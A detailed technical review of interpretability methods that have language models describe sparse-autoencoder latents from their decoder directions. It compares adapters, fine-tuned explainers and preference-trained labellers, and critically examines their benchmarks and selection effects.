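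The same matrix works well on a different kind of vector. Pepper and colleagues ran the prompt "Tell me about" followed by each of about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, recorded the residual stream at layer 19, and subtracted the average over all topics. On these vectors, the full matrix had the lowest validation loss of any adapter form, 1.16 compared with 1.37 for a scale and a bias. When they used the generated descriptions of held-out topics as search queries, the right topic came first 94% of the time, compared with 1% for untrained self-explanation.

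The difference probably arises because the topic vectors occupy far fewer dimensions than the decoder directions. More than 90% of the variance in the topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, while the decoder directions spread over nearly all 4,096. For vectors confined to 200 dimensions, only the matrix's action on those dimensions matters, so it has about 0.8 million useful parameters (200 × 4,096). For latents, all 16.8 million parameters are available, and only tens of thousands of labels constrain them. Most decoder directions then have some component that few others share, and the matrix can use it to steer that one latent towards its own label. The matrix then works like a lookup table for the latents it was trained on, which doesn't help it label new ones.

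The number of descriptions doesn't seem to explain why the matrix overfitted on latents but not on topics. Topics had about 17 descriptions each and latents only one, but the matrix still didn't overfit with one description per topic, and it still overfitted with six paraphrased labels per latent.

Adapters with fewer parameters also transfer better between the two kinds of vector. On Llama Scope latents, a scale-and-bias adapter trained only on topics had a hit rate of 39.3%, compared with 30.1% for untrained self-explanation and 22.1% for a full matrix trained on topics. (The hit rate is the share of texts written to fit a label that activate the latent.) On Gemma 2 9B, however, all the adapters trained on topics did worse on latents than untrained self-explanation.

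Validation loss is also a poor guide to which adapter writes the best labels. On a Gemma dictionary of 131,000 latents, the three main forms finished in opposite orders on the two measures:

| Form | Validation loss (lower is better) | Hit rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and bias | 2.008 | 38.9% |
| Full matrix | 1.986 | 37.0% |
| Scale, bias and low-rank term | 1.879 | 32.8% |

The loss rewards an adapter for reproducing existing labels, including their mistakes and their favourite phrases.

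### Six candidates for each latent

The adapter learns its own scale, but the experimenters still vary the scale of the input. They multiply $v$ by factors from 0.1 to 23.3, each about 1.6 times the one before, and use a small calibration run to find the six consecutive factors that work best for each method and dictionary. Each latent then gets six descriptions.

The hit rate is measured in two rounds. The first selects the description that does best on very short conversations from the language model, and the second scores that description again on new ones. The second round is needed because the best of several noisy scores is too high even when all the candidates are identical. For example, a label that works half the time, tested six times on ten conversations each time, will score about 70% in its best test.

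These are the hit rates after the second round. The "Existing label" column uses six copies of one label from activating text, and the next column replaces five of those copies with paraphrases.

| Dictionary | Untrained | Existing label | Label and paraphrases | Trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, 8B | 30.1% | 36.6% | 41.1% | 47.6% |
| Goodfire, 8B | 36.4% | 50.8% | 56.1% | 59.2% |
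| Gemma Scope, 9B | 28.5% | 32.6% | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Goodfire, 70B | 48.1% | 50.0% | 60.4% | 69.7% |

The abstract reports the 70B result as 70% compared with 50%, but it compares six different descriptions from the adapter with six copies of a single description, and choosing among copies can't improve the score. Replacing the copies with paraphrases, which add no information about the latent, closes more than half of the gap and leaves the adapter with a still large lead of 9.3 points. The lead is about three points on the 8B Goodfire dictionary and disappears on Gemma. The 47.6% for Llama Scope comes from an adapter trained on Goodfire's labels, so it doesn't show an adapter beating the labels it was trained on.

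The baseline score in the headline comparison has also changed. In *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, the version of the work listed by the ICLR conference, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues report 71% for the adapter and 63% for the baseline. The adapter's score is almost the same in both versions, so its lead grew from 8 points to 20 mainly because the baseline fell. The correction for noisy selection may partly explain the drop, but it should have lowered the adapter's score somewhat too.

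Even the comparison with paraphrases slightly favors the adapter. If the original label is wrong, all five paraphrases will usually be wrong in the same way, while the adapter's six descriptions can be six different guesses. A stricter test would have the standard pipeline write six labels from different samples of activating text and choose the one with the highest hit rate.

Detection tests how well a judge given the label can tell activating passages from others. The adapter's advantage on this test depends on the model. For Llama Scope at 8B, the best adapter and the existing label both had an F1 score of 0.722, and the paraphrases scored 0.712. At 70B, the scale-and-bias adapter scored 0.760, compared with 0.701 for the paraphrases, 0.673 for the repeated label and 0.538 for untrained self-explanation.

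At 70B, coverage (the share of latents with at least one hit) was 83.2% for the adapter, 79.8% for the paraphrases, 71.5% for the repeated label and 61.9% for untrained self-explanation. These figures come from the first round of testing, so a single lucky hit is enough for a latent to count as covered.

### How much of the score comes from selection?

Probably a lot of it. In a side experiment, Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on Goodfire labels that they had converted to capitals. After selection it did almost as well as the normal adapter, with a hit rate of 60.7% compared with 61.8% on the same 1,000 latents. They also measured it at each scale separately:

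| Scale | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

The best fixed scale gives 42.8%, and choosing the best description for each latent raises this by about 18 points. Existing Goodfire labels score about 50% without this selection. So an adapter that wrote one untested description per latent would probably do worse than the labels it learned from. The comparison is rough, because the capitals may have lowered the adapter's score a little and the samples of latents differ, but I expect the gap is too wide for these two factors to explain.

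The selection method also determines what evidence a label depends on. Choosing by hit rate doesn't need a corpus, but it does need the latent's activations on generated text, so the labels don't come from the decoder direction alone. Choosing by detection score uses existing activating passages, so the 0.760 at 70B is for descriptions that the experimenters chose using activation examples.

The two scores come from different sets of descriptions because the best description is chosen separately for each measure, and the two choices can be very different. For one latent, "Rhetorical questions and statements of disbelief or astonishment" had a perfect detection score, but none of the conversations written to fit it activated the latent. Another candidate for the same latent, about a pun on "chicken" and "egg", had a hit rate of 100% and a detection score of zero. This latent is among the most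 extreme cases in the sample, but the description with the best hit rate came from a higher scale than the one with the best detection score in 17 of the 20 latents with the largest disagreements for each 70B adapter. Low scales tend to give broad categories, which help a judge sort passages, while high scales tend to give narrow concepts, which are more reliable for writing new text.

Training does widen the range of scales that work. Pepper and colleagues counted, for 3,243 Llama Scope latents, at how many of the six scales the description produced at least one hit in ten attempts:

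| Working scales | Untrained | Trained adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,661 | 1,018 |
| One to five | 1,292 | 1,321 |
| All six | 290 | 904 |

The share of latents with a working description at every scale rises from 9% to 28%, and the share with no working description at any scale falls from 51% to 31%. A description needs only one hit in ten to count as working, so fewer latents have a good description than have a working one.

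### What the bias supplies

Adding the bias lowers the loss from 4.543 to 1.787. This is about 85% of the improvement from no adapter to the best one, a figure that Pepper and colleagues emphasise. The bias is the same for every latent, so most of what the adapter learns is not specific to any latent.

If the input is zero, $f(0) = b$, and the model describes only the bias. With an adapter trained on Llama Scope labels, the model answered "references to specific locations and their characteristics". With one trained on Goodfire labels, it answered "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". With one trained on Wikipedia topics, it answered "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". Each answer is a typical label from the adapter's training set. The last one is very specific even though the input contained no information, so a detailed description is not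 evidence that the model found the details in the vector.

The experiment with capitals separates the effects of the bias and the vector. At a scale of 0.5, the bias dominates, and every description is in capitals but few are right. Results are best at intermediate scales, where the bias sets the form of the answer and the vector still determines its content. At 5.5, the vector dominates, the capitals are almost gone, and accuracy falls. This suggests that scale remains a problem after training because too little of the vector produces a generic label and too much overrides the bias.

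The 85% is a share of the loss, not of the hit rate. A large part of the loss comes from predictable words such as "references to" and from predicting where to stop. The untrained prompt is worded as a request for a meaning, so the model writes dictionary definitions, and the bias corrects this. A better prompt might achieve some of the same improvement without training.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, note that researchers dispute whether such descriptions reflect the target model's internals or the describer's own knowledge. The form of the scale-and-bias adapter partly answers this question in its case. The adapter multiplies every direction by the same number and adds the same vector, so it can't store a label for any particular latent. Any difference between latents' descriptions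 must come from the decoder directions and the frozen model's response to them. Low-rank and full-matrix adapters have enough capacity to learn shortcuts, and so do explainers whose own weights are trained.

The hit rates support the same conclusion. At a scale of 0.5, where the bias largely determines the answer, the hit rate is 12.6%, a rough baseline for generic labels. The rise to 42.8% at a scale of 2.1 must depend on the vector.

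A test on ordinary activations gives more direct evidence. Pepper and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the country where the author of *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair* was born, and it answered "Chile" without naming Pablo Neruda. They then used an adapter trained on Wikipedia topics to have the model describe its own activation at each token and layer. No description named Neruda before the word "Love" in the title. At the end of "Poems", up to nine in ten descriptions named him, depending on the layer. If the name came from the bias, it should have appeared at the earlier tokens too.

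Across 500 such questions, the adapter recovered the unstated name at least once in 91.0%, versus 56.4% without training. This standard is loose because each question gets thousands of descriptions. An adapter trained on latents reached only 66.4%, partly because it often described the current token instead of the associations that token triggered.

### Latent 41101

One latent from a Goodfire dictionary shows how an adapter can produce better descriptions than the labels it was trained on. The latent's existing label, "the assistant should complete a code snippet", is attached to 51 latents, so it can hardly describe them all precisely. The experimenters kept this latent out of training and generated descriptions at three scales, shortened here.

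| Source | Scale | Description | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing label | – | Completing a code snippet | 2% |
| Untrained | 1 | A small hill or mound of earth | 0% |
| Untrained | 2 | A device that detects and reports an event | 17% |
| Untrained | 3 | A formal meeting or gathering | 3% |
| Adapter | 1 | Event listeners and callback functions in code | 100% |
| Adapter | 2 | Code that defines an event handler or callback | 98% |
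| Adapter | 3 | Code that defines an event-handling function | 100% |

An event handler is code that runs when something happens, such as a mouse click. The existing label's low score is a useful control because conversations about completing a snippet would also have activated the latent if it fired on code in general. So the adapter's descriptions identify something narrower, although a high hit rate can't rule out other triggers that they miss.

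The untrained description at scale 2 is close to correct, but it treats events and notifications as a physical device. The model could apparently extract part of the meaning from the vector before training. The bias adds the missing assumption that the answer will be a pattern in text or code.

Pepper and colleagues say they picked this example for its effect, but it isn't unique. For 30 of 4,541 held-out latents in the 8B Goodfire dictionary, the existing label failed in every paraphrase, while a description from self-explanation worked ten times out of ten. The same was true of 87 of 3,243 latents in Llama Scope. Such cases are rare, but the criterion is extreme, so smaller improvements must be more common.

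### How noisy labels can train a better labeler

A line fitted through scattered measurements often lies closer to the truth than the individual points do, because it has only two parameters and can't follow every point's error. A scale-and-bias adapter works the same way. It has 4,097 parameters to fit to tens of thousands of labels, so one bad label shifts the bias only slightly, and thousands of others offset it. A full matrix loses this advantage because it has enough parameters to fit the individual errors. Once the adapter has learned what a label looks like, the frozen model supplies the meaning of each new latent.

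Performance on the 8B Goodfire dictionary improved steadily up to about 20,000 to 30,000 labeled latents and only slowly after that. Training the adapter therefore takes a fair number of labels from activating text, even though the trained adapter can explain latents without them. The labels can be pooled across layers, since one adapter trained on all 32 layers of Llama Scope did slightly better than 32 adapters trained on one layer each, even though it received no information about which layer a latent came from. Directions may keep their meaning from layer to layer, or the same bias may simply be useful at every layer.

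Averaging only removes errors that differ from label to label. The adapter also learns mistakes that most of the labels share, as with the Goodfire adapter, which tends to begin with "The assistant is". Meng and colleagues filter out unreliable labels before training their explainer, but a filter that compares labels with activating text will keep a label that fits the text even if it omits the latent's effect on the output. Training on such labels does little to teach an adapter to describe that effect, even though the adapter's input is the vector that the latent writes. Hit rate and detection wouldn't reveal the omission, because both measure only what activates the latent.

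## What does fine-tuning an explainer on decoder directions achieve?

Fine-tuning on decoder directions and their labels turns a language model into an explainer that can label a new latent from its direction alone, in a single attempt. Unlike training an adapter, fine-tuning changes the model's own weights, which gives it more capacity both to learn the task and to memorise its training labels. The best explainers write labels about as good as the ones they learned from. One that also learns from the latents' activations writes better labels than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on most measures. But nearly all of these explainers start from labels based on activating text, so they still depend on an earlier corpus search.

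### Training on Llama Scope labels

Li and colleagues trained their explainers on the Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 131,000 latents per layer. They prompted each explainer with a question about what a feature means at a given layer, and inserted the decoder direction at the embedding layer as if it were a token. The explainer learned to produce the latent's Neuronpedia label, using the same loss as for an adapter. The full training set has roughly four million labels, and the test set has 50 unseen latents from each of 31 layers.

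The researchers compared the trained explainers with two methods that need less compute. Untrained self-explanation generates a description at each of five injection scales, and only the best one counts. The lookup copies the label of the training latent whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with the new latent's direction. The last column of the table shows how the explainers scored on ordinary residual stream vectors from web text, although they were trained only on latents. All scores are multiplied by 100.

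| Explainer | Agreement with Neuronpedia | Simulation, latents | Simulation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Label of the nearest training latent | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
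| Untrained self-explanation, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Neuronpedia label | 100 | 43.3 | – |

### How much of this is guessing?

The lookup gets 58.5 on agreement without using a language model. With four million labels available, there is often one from a similar latent that roughly fits a new latent. An explainer could therefore score fairly well by memorising its training set and guessing from similar directions. The trained Llama explainer beats the lookup by almost 18 points on agreement and 11 on simulation, so it does more than copy the nearest match. A lookup that blended the labels of several neighbours would probably close some of this gap, but nobody has tested one here.

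The comparison with untrained self-explanation is harder to interpret, because training adds 36 points on agreement but only 9 on simulation. Untrained descriptions also do worse than copied labels on agreement, probably because they read like dictionary definitions, while copied labels have the wording and level of detail of Neuronpedia labels. Untrained descriptions do better on simulation, probably because they are at least about the right latent. If phrasing explains the agreement scores, much of the gain in agreement comes from learning how to phrase a label. The simulation gap better reflects how much more the trained model extracts from the vector, although it also depends somewhat on phrasing.

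Besides the vector, the only information about the latent in the explainer's prompt is its layer number. When Li and colleagues removed that number from 100 prompts, 77% of the first ten tokens of the descriptions stayed the same, and 75% did when they used a wrong number. The details in a description must therefore come from the vector or from the explainer's general tendencies.

In another of their experiments, the model could infer far more from the prompt alone. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer to a question changes when they overwrite part of its residual stream with a vector from a different prompt. Its predictions were exactly right 64.0% of the time with the vector as input and 59.9% without it. Most of its accuracy came from the text of the question, which is a good reason to run the same control on any explainer whose prompt includes text.

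Li and colleagues also inspected 100 descriptions that scored zero for agreement. They attributed only about 28% of these failures to the explainer, 43.5% to bad reference labels, 11% to mistakes by the judge model, and 18% to latents that almost never fire. One latent, for example, responds to phrases such as "rather than". The explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts, while Neuronpedia's label describes technical terms about algorithms. The researchers were grading their own model, but the simulation scores also suggest that the reference labels are often wrong.

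### Does a model explain itself better than another model does?

Li and colleagues' results on unseen latents don't show that a trained model explains itself more accurately than other trained models do. They hypothesise that it does, because a model has "privileged access" to its own internals. On agreement, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct match or slightly exceed Llama-3.1-8B, the model being explained. The 70B model with a pre-trained projection matches it on simulation. In a smaller test on Gemma 2 9B, the instruction-tuned version described the base model's latents much better than the base model did, scoring 57.1 on agreement compared with 43.5.

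The results fit a simpler explanation, that an explainer does well if it uses the same directions for the same things as the target model. Llama-3-8B's activations on the target's latents correlate at 0.94 with the target's own, and those of the instruction-tuned version at 0.89. Qwen's directions have no such relation to Llama's. Li and colleagues gave Qwen and the 70B model a linear projection that maps the target's vectors into the explainer's space. If the projection starts out random, the explainer has to learn this mapping from the labels. Training the 70B model's projection first, on pairs of activations from the same text, raised its agreement score from 63.9 to 74.1. They didn't do this for Qwen, so its lower score is weak evidence about whether another model can explain Llama.

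Shared directions matter most when labels are scarce. With 1,024 labels per layer, or about 32,000 in total, the Llama explainer reached 71% of its final agreement score (about 54 points), and Qwen reached 35% of its own (about 25 points). The lookup scored 32 and untrained self-explanation scored 40. On simulation, the Llama explainer then scored about 36, no better than the best of five untrained descriptions. So training on the first 32,000 labels seems mainly to get the model to write a label in the right form, at one fixed scale, without anyone having to choose among five attempts.

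The prediction experiment with Qwen is better evidence that a model has some advantage in explaining itself, though not because it interprets its own vectors better. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict Qwen's answers, was exactly right 54.1% of the time when given the vector. Qwen did better even without the vector, so much of its lead must come from information it already has about how it tends to answer such questions. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues) reports a related effect in which models trained to explain the predictions of similar models often give explanations more faithful to their own current behaviour.

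### Injecting the direction at its own layer

SAEVerbalizer, the method of Meng and colleagues, inserts each decoder direction at the layer the latent comes from. The prompt is always the same and ends with "The target concept is:". At each of the last four positions of the formatted prompt, the method changes the residual stream vector $h_s$ to

$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

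where $v$ is the decoder direction, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the four residual stream vectors, and $\alpha$ sets the relative strength. Meng and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.2$, so if the average length is 50, they add a vector of length 10. This removes differences in length between decoder directions and adjusts the injection to the size of the surrounding activations.

Training updates only the layers above the injection point, plus the final normalisation and the output matrix. The layers below stay frozen because the dictionary was fitted to their activations, so changing them would change what the decoder directions mean.

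The scale $\alpha$, which caused most of the trouble for untrained self-explanation, matters little here between 0.1 and 1.0. Meng and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each value they tested in that range, and agreement on the main test set stayed between 53% and 56%. This is likely because the prompt never changes and the layers below are frozen, so the original vectors $h_s$ are identical for every latent. The trained layers can learn to ignore this constant part and respond to whatever differs. At $\alpha = 0.01$, agreement fell to 16%. That figure is also a rough upper limit on what guessing could achieve, because an explainer that ignored the vector would write the same label for every latent and should do no better. At least 40 of the 56 points therefore depend on a readable signal from the decoder direction.

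Training also helps the explainer with latents that respond to strings of letters. The untrained model tended to describe these as words with meanings. For a latent that fires on words beginning with "gu", such as "guarana" and "gucci", the trained explainer wrote "gu- prefix".

### Agreement by model size, layer and amount of data

Meng and colleagues measure agreement only on latents that pass their quality filter. A judge model rates how consistent a latent's activating passages are and how specific its Neuronpedia label is, and checks how many of the passages the label fits. The main test set, Global Gold, contains 1,000 latents with top marks for consistency and specificity and a label that fits at least 87.5% of the passages. Only a small part of a dictionary is likely to meet this standard.

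These are the Global Gold scores, in percent, for explainers based on three sizes of Gemma 3, each with 12,000 training pairs:

| Position of the layer in the model | 1B | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter of the way up | 14.6 | 35.2 | 49.2 |
| Halfway | 17.1 | 30.4 | 39.6 |
| About two thirds | 8.6 | 20.6 | 37.1 |
| About 85% | 4.2 | 10.0 | 20.2 |

Larger models do better at every depth, and agreement mostly falls from early layers to late ones, whereas vocabulary projection works best near the output. SAEVerbalizer's design may partly explain this decline. A direction inserted at 85% of the depth has few layers left to turn it into a description, and training can change only those layers. Inserting late-layer directions near the model's input, as Li and colleagues do, would avoid this problem. Each score also comes from a different dictionary, and some dictionaries may have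 latents that are easier to describe.

Meng and colleagues varied the amount of training data for layer 16 of the 27B model. Agreement on Global Gold was 1.2% without training, 41.3% with 1,500 pairs, 49.2% with 12,000 and 56.1% with 48,000. The jump from 1% to 41% probably overstates how much the model learned about reading vectors. Nobody had tuned the injection strength or the prompt for the untrained model, and untrained self-explanation usually does far better than 1% when the strength is tuned. Training on 1,500 pairs is unlikely to teach a model many new concepts, so it more plausibly teaches the model to treat the injected vector as the answer to the question. Each configuration had only one training run, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

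General latents need even less data. The dictionaries use a Matryoshka design, which trains the first latents to give a usable reconstruction on their own, and these latents tend to have clearer labels. On 200 of them, agreement was already 74% with 1,500 pairs and stopped improving after reaching 80.5% with 12,000.

### New dictionaries and other models

An explainer would save much more work if researchers could reuse it on other dictionaries. Meng and colleagues applied the 27B explainer, without further training, to a smaller dictionary of 65,000 latents for the same layer. It scored 65.9% on that dictionary's Global Gold set, compared with 56.1% on the larger dictionary it had trained on. The score may be higher because the smaller dictionary contains broader, easier latents. Two dictionaries for the same layer may also learn many nearly identical directions, and the researchers kept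 training and test latents apart only within the first dictionary. They didn't include a lookup baseline, which would show how many of the "new" latents have close copies in the training data.

Transfer to another model takes an additional step, because its vectors lie in a different space. Meng and colleagues ran the same text through a source model and the 27B model and trained a map

$$A(x) = Wx + b$$

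to predict the 27B model's layer-16 vector from the source model's vector at the same token. A decoder direction is something the source model adds to its residual stream, so its translation is the change it causes in the output of the map:

$$A(h + v) - A(h) = Wv$$

The bias cancels, and the explainer receives $Wv$. This needs only ordinary text, with no labels for the source model. It is easier if both models split text into the same tokens, as the Gemma 3 models do.

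| Source of the latents | Explainer trained on that model | Map and 27B explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 14.7% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | 39.4% | 32.1% |

The 27B model explains the 1B model's latents slightly better than the 1B model does, and the 4B model's latents somewhat worse than the 4B model does. Agreement on the 1B latents is low even with the much larger explainer, so the 1B model's size can't be the only reason for its low scores. Either those latents are harder to describe or the map loses much of their meaning. The map probably does lose something, since the 27B model scores lower on the 4B latents than the 4B model does. Still, the 27B model got nearly a third of the 4B test latents right by this measure without ever training on a label for the 4B model.

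### Adding and reversing directions

If an explainer had only memorised which regions of the space go with which labels, it should do poorly on inputs unlike any latent. Meng and colleagues tested this by injecting two decoder directions at once, each at half strength.

| First latent alone | Second latent alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| river names and descriptions | overflowing | river overflow |
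| love and enthusiasm | coffee and its contexts | love of coffee |
| firmware updates and security | version numbers | software version numbers |

These are selected examples, and the researchers report no success rate. But training never included a combined direction, and a lookup would have returned the label of the closer latent. "Love of coffee" also expresses a relation between the two concepts, which the model presumably supplied from its knowledge of language. This helps in this test but could mislead in others, because the model will also produce a sensible phrase for two unrelated latents.

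The researchers also reversed single directions by changing the sign of $\alpha$. A latent's activation is never negative, so a reversed direction has no established meaning to check its description against. The descriptions stayed on related topics. For example, "lessons learned" and "lessons" both became "lesson plan", although the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is only 0.09. Meng and colleagues take the matching shifts as evidence that the explainer captures how meaning varies with the sign of a direction. But a fluent, on-topic label for a reversed direction could hide the difference between promoting a concept and suppressing it.

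### Rewarding labels that activate the latent

Training an explainer only to imitate labels gives it no signal when a label is wrong. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second training stage that uses the latent's own activations as feedback. The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 to 40,000 default Neuronpedia labels. The method inserts the decoder direction at a placeholder after the second layer, scaled to the length of the residual stream vector there.

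In the second stage, the explainer writes six candidate labels for each of 5,000 to 10,000 new latents. Another language model writes four texts to fit each candidate, and the candidate's score is the latent's highest activation on any of those texts. He and colleagues choose the highest-scoring candidate as the winner. The loser is normally the highest-scoring candidate at least 15% below the winner.

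Suppose the six candidates score 60, 54, 48, 10, 0 and 0. The winner is the one with 60, and the cutoff for losers is 51, so the loser is the one with 48. He et al. describe losers as plausible labels that fail to activate the latent, but under this rule a loser can activate it quite strongly. The explainer then learns to prefer the label that activates the latent more strongly, even if both labels are correct. The method also discards latents for which no candidate reaches a minimum activation, so the explainer gets no feedback on the latents it describes worst.

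The explainer then trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y_w)$ and $\pi(y_l)$ are the probabilities that the explainer gives to the winning and losing labels, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the explainer from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. If the explainer doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls to about 0.63. He et al. run two rounds, and the improved explainer generates new candidates for the second.

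For a latent related to warships, the first stage produced the label "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from this label activated the latent strongly. After one round of preference training, the label mentioned shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and 80% of the texts activated the latent strongly. After the second round, the label mentioned the commissioning and cancellation of Royal Navy ships, and the share rose to 100%.

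### Comparison with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

He and colleagues compared SAEExplainer's labels with Neuronpedia's default labels from GPT-4o mini and its newer labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on 300 unseen latents in each layer. Their generation accuracy is the share of ten texts written for a label that push the latent above half of its highest recorded activation. This is stricter than the generation hit rate, which counts any activation.

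| Generation accuracy | Default | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 40.0% | 38.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8% | 49.4% | 49.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 55.7% | 54.5% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 27.9% | 49.7% | 46.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6% | 44.4% | 35.3% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 26.6% |

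SAEExplainer scores highest in every row, by 10 to 27 points over the default labels and by 3 to 9 over the best other method. The default labels are a weak baseline, since replacing GPT-4o mini with a stronger model raises generation accuracy by up to 22 points. When a method beats only the default labels, including in the studies by Li and colleagues, its advantage may come more from GPT-4o mini's weakness as a summariser than from the limits of activating text as evidence.

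SAEExplainer also leads on the output score, where chance is 33.3%, in every layer but one.

| Output score | Default | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 62.7% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 57.3% | 63.0% | 64.0% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 69.3% | 71.7% | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 69.0% | 73.3% | 75.7% | 77.0% |
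| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 64.0% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 33.0% | 39.3% | 40.0% | 38.3% |

SAEExplainer loses to both of the stronger models in the last row, and also on the input score in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, where it gets 84.3% and they each get 86.3%. These losses, like several of its wins, are small enough to be noise. For layer 15 of Llama, He and colleagues estimate that it leads GPT-5 by 6.0 points on the output score, with a 95% interval from 0 to 12, and by 5.9 points on generation accuracy. The generation accuracy estimate puts GPT-5's labels at 52.5%, but their main results give 54.5%, which would reduce the lead to 3.9 points.

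### The reward and the scores overlap

Generation accuracy and the reward are almost the same test. In both, a language model writes texts from the label, and the score depends on the latent's activation on them. The input score also depends on activation on generated texts, as does the average activation, another measure on which SAEExplainer does well. To reduce the overlap, He and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing. This guards against labels that exploit a particular wording of the instructions, but it doesn't make the tests independent of the reward.

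The gains from preference training are largest on the measures closest to the reward. In layer 15 of Llama, the first round raised generation accuracy by 26%, the input score by 20 points and the output score by only 5 points. When He and colleagues raised the number of candidates per latent from two to ten in another layer, generation accuracy rose and the output score fell. They acknowledge a trade-off between maximising activation and describing the latent's broader meaning.

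The reward doesn't penalise a label for being too narrow. In one example from He and colleagues, the label uses 30 words to list the Dart programming language, a particular file, a class called "Zone", and the concepts "async" and "Future". A sentence written from this label contains nearly all of these terms and reaches an activation of 135.5, well above the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded, 80.6. He and colleagues present this as evidence that the label is accurate. It does show that the label contains real triggers, and the default label, about web development, led to no activation. But a list of strong triggers can leave out most of the text on which a latent fires more weakly. The main comparison doesn't include a detection test on ordinary activating passages, which would reveal such omissions.

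He and colleagues also check whether dissimilar latents get similar labels. They take the 10% of latent pairs with the least similar decoder directions and measure what share are also among the 10% with the most similar labels. The share is 15.9% for default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. Labels assigned at random would score about 10%, so the default labels are worse than random by this measure, probably because many latents share vague descriptions. Long, detailed labels have an advantage here too, whether or not the details are right.

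The output score is the most independent of these tests, since neither the training labels nor the reward involves steering. SAEExplainer's lead of about eight points for Gemma 2 9B therefore suggests that the decoder direction gives it some information about effects that the activating passages don't provide. Longer labels may account for part of the lead, because they give the judge more words to match against the steered text.

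Regardless of these details, SAEExplainer has the practical advantage of testing descriptions during training, so afterwards it can label each latent with a single description and no further runs of the target model. Pepper and colleagues, by contrast, got much of their adapters' performance by testing six descriptions of every latent and keeping the best.

### Explainers for whole activations

Other explainers are trained on a model's residual-stream activations as it processes text, and labelling latents is at most a side task for them. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* presents language models trained to answer any question about such activations. In one demonstration, the oracle extracted a secret word from the activations of a model that had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about the word without saying it. More training data and more varied data both improve the oracles, though adding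 latent labelling to the training tasks had mixed results.

An oracle can also label a latent when given its decoder direction. In tests by He and colleagues, the oracles' labels scored 1 to 8 points below the default Neuronpedia labels on generation accuracy in all six layers. On the output score, they were slightly higher in four layers and lower in two. A general explainer is therefore not far behind GPT-4o mini with activating passages, but well behind SAEExplainer and the stronger models.

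Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, train without any labels, so they don't depend on labels based on activating text. An ordinary autoencoder compresses a vector into a set of numbers and reconstructs the vector from them. A natural language autoencoder uses text instead of numbers. One language model describes the vector, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description. The first model improves by writing descriptions that let the second recover more of the vector. However, a description could help the second model without meaning the same thing to a human reader.

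Meng and colleagues classify the method as one that describes activations in context rather than decoder directions. Neither they nor He and colleagues compare their explainers with it, so its accuracy on latents is an open question. A decoder direction is only one of the many components that add up to a real activation, so a model trained on activations may not handle decoder directions well. However, the explainers of Li and colleagues did transfer from latents to whole activations, which is some reason to expect that the reverse could work.

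### Where the training labels come from

The other explainers can all work without activating text once trained, but their training requires labels made from it. Li and colleagues used up to four million labels, though about 32,000 were enough to reach most of the final agreement score. SAEVerbalizer does best with 48,000, each of which must pass a filter that compares it with up to 12 activating passages. SAEExplainer's first stage uses at least 10,000. Its preference stage uses latents without labels, but enlarging the first stage gave better results than using the same latents for more varied preference data.

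So researchers still need a corpus search, but they can run it once and reuse the result many times. The explainer can label the rest of the dictionary. According to Meng and colleagues' results, it can also label a second dictionary for the same layer or, with some loss, the latents of a related model. How much work this saves depends on how widely the explainer transfers. Meng and colleagues tested only models in the Gemma 3 family, and SAEExplainer has a separate explainer for each layer.

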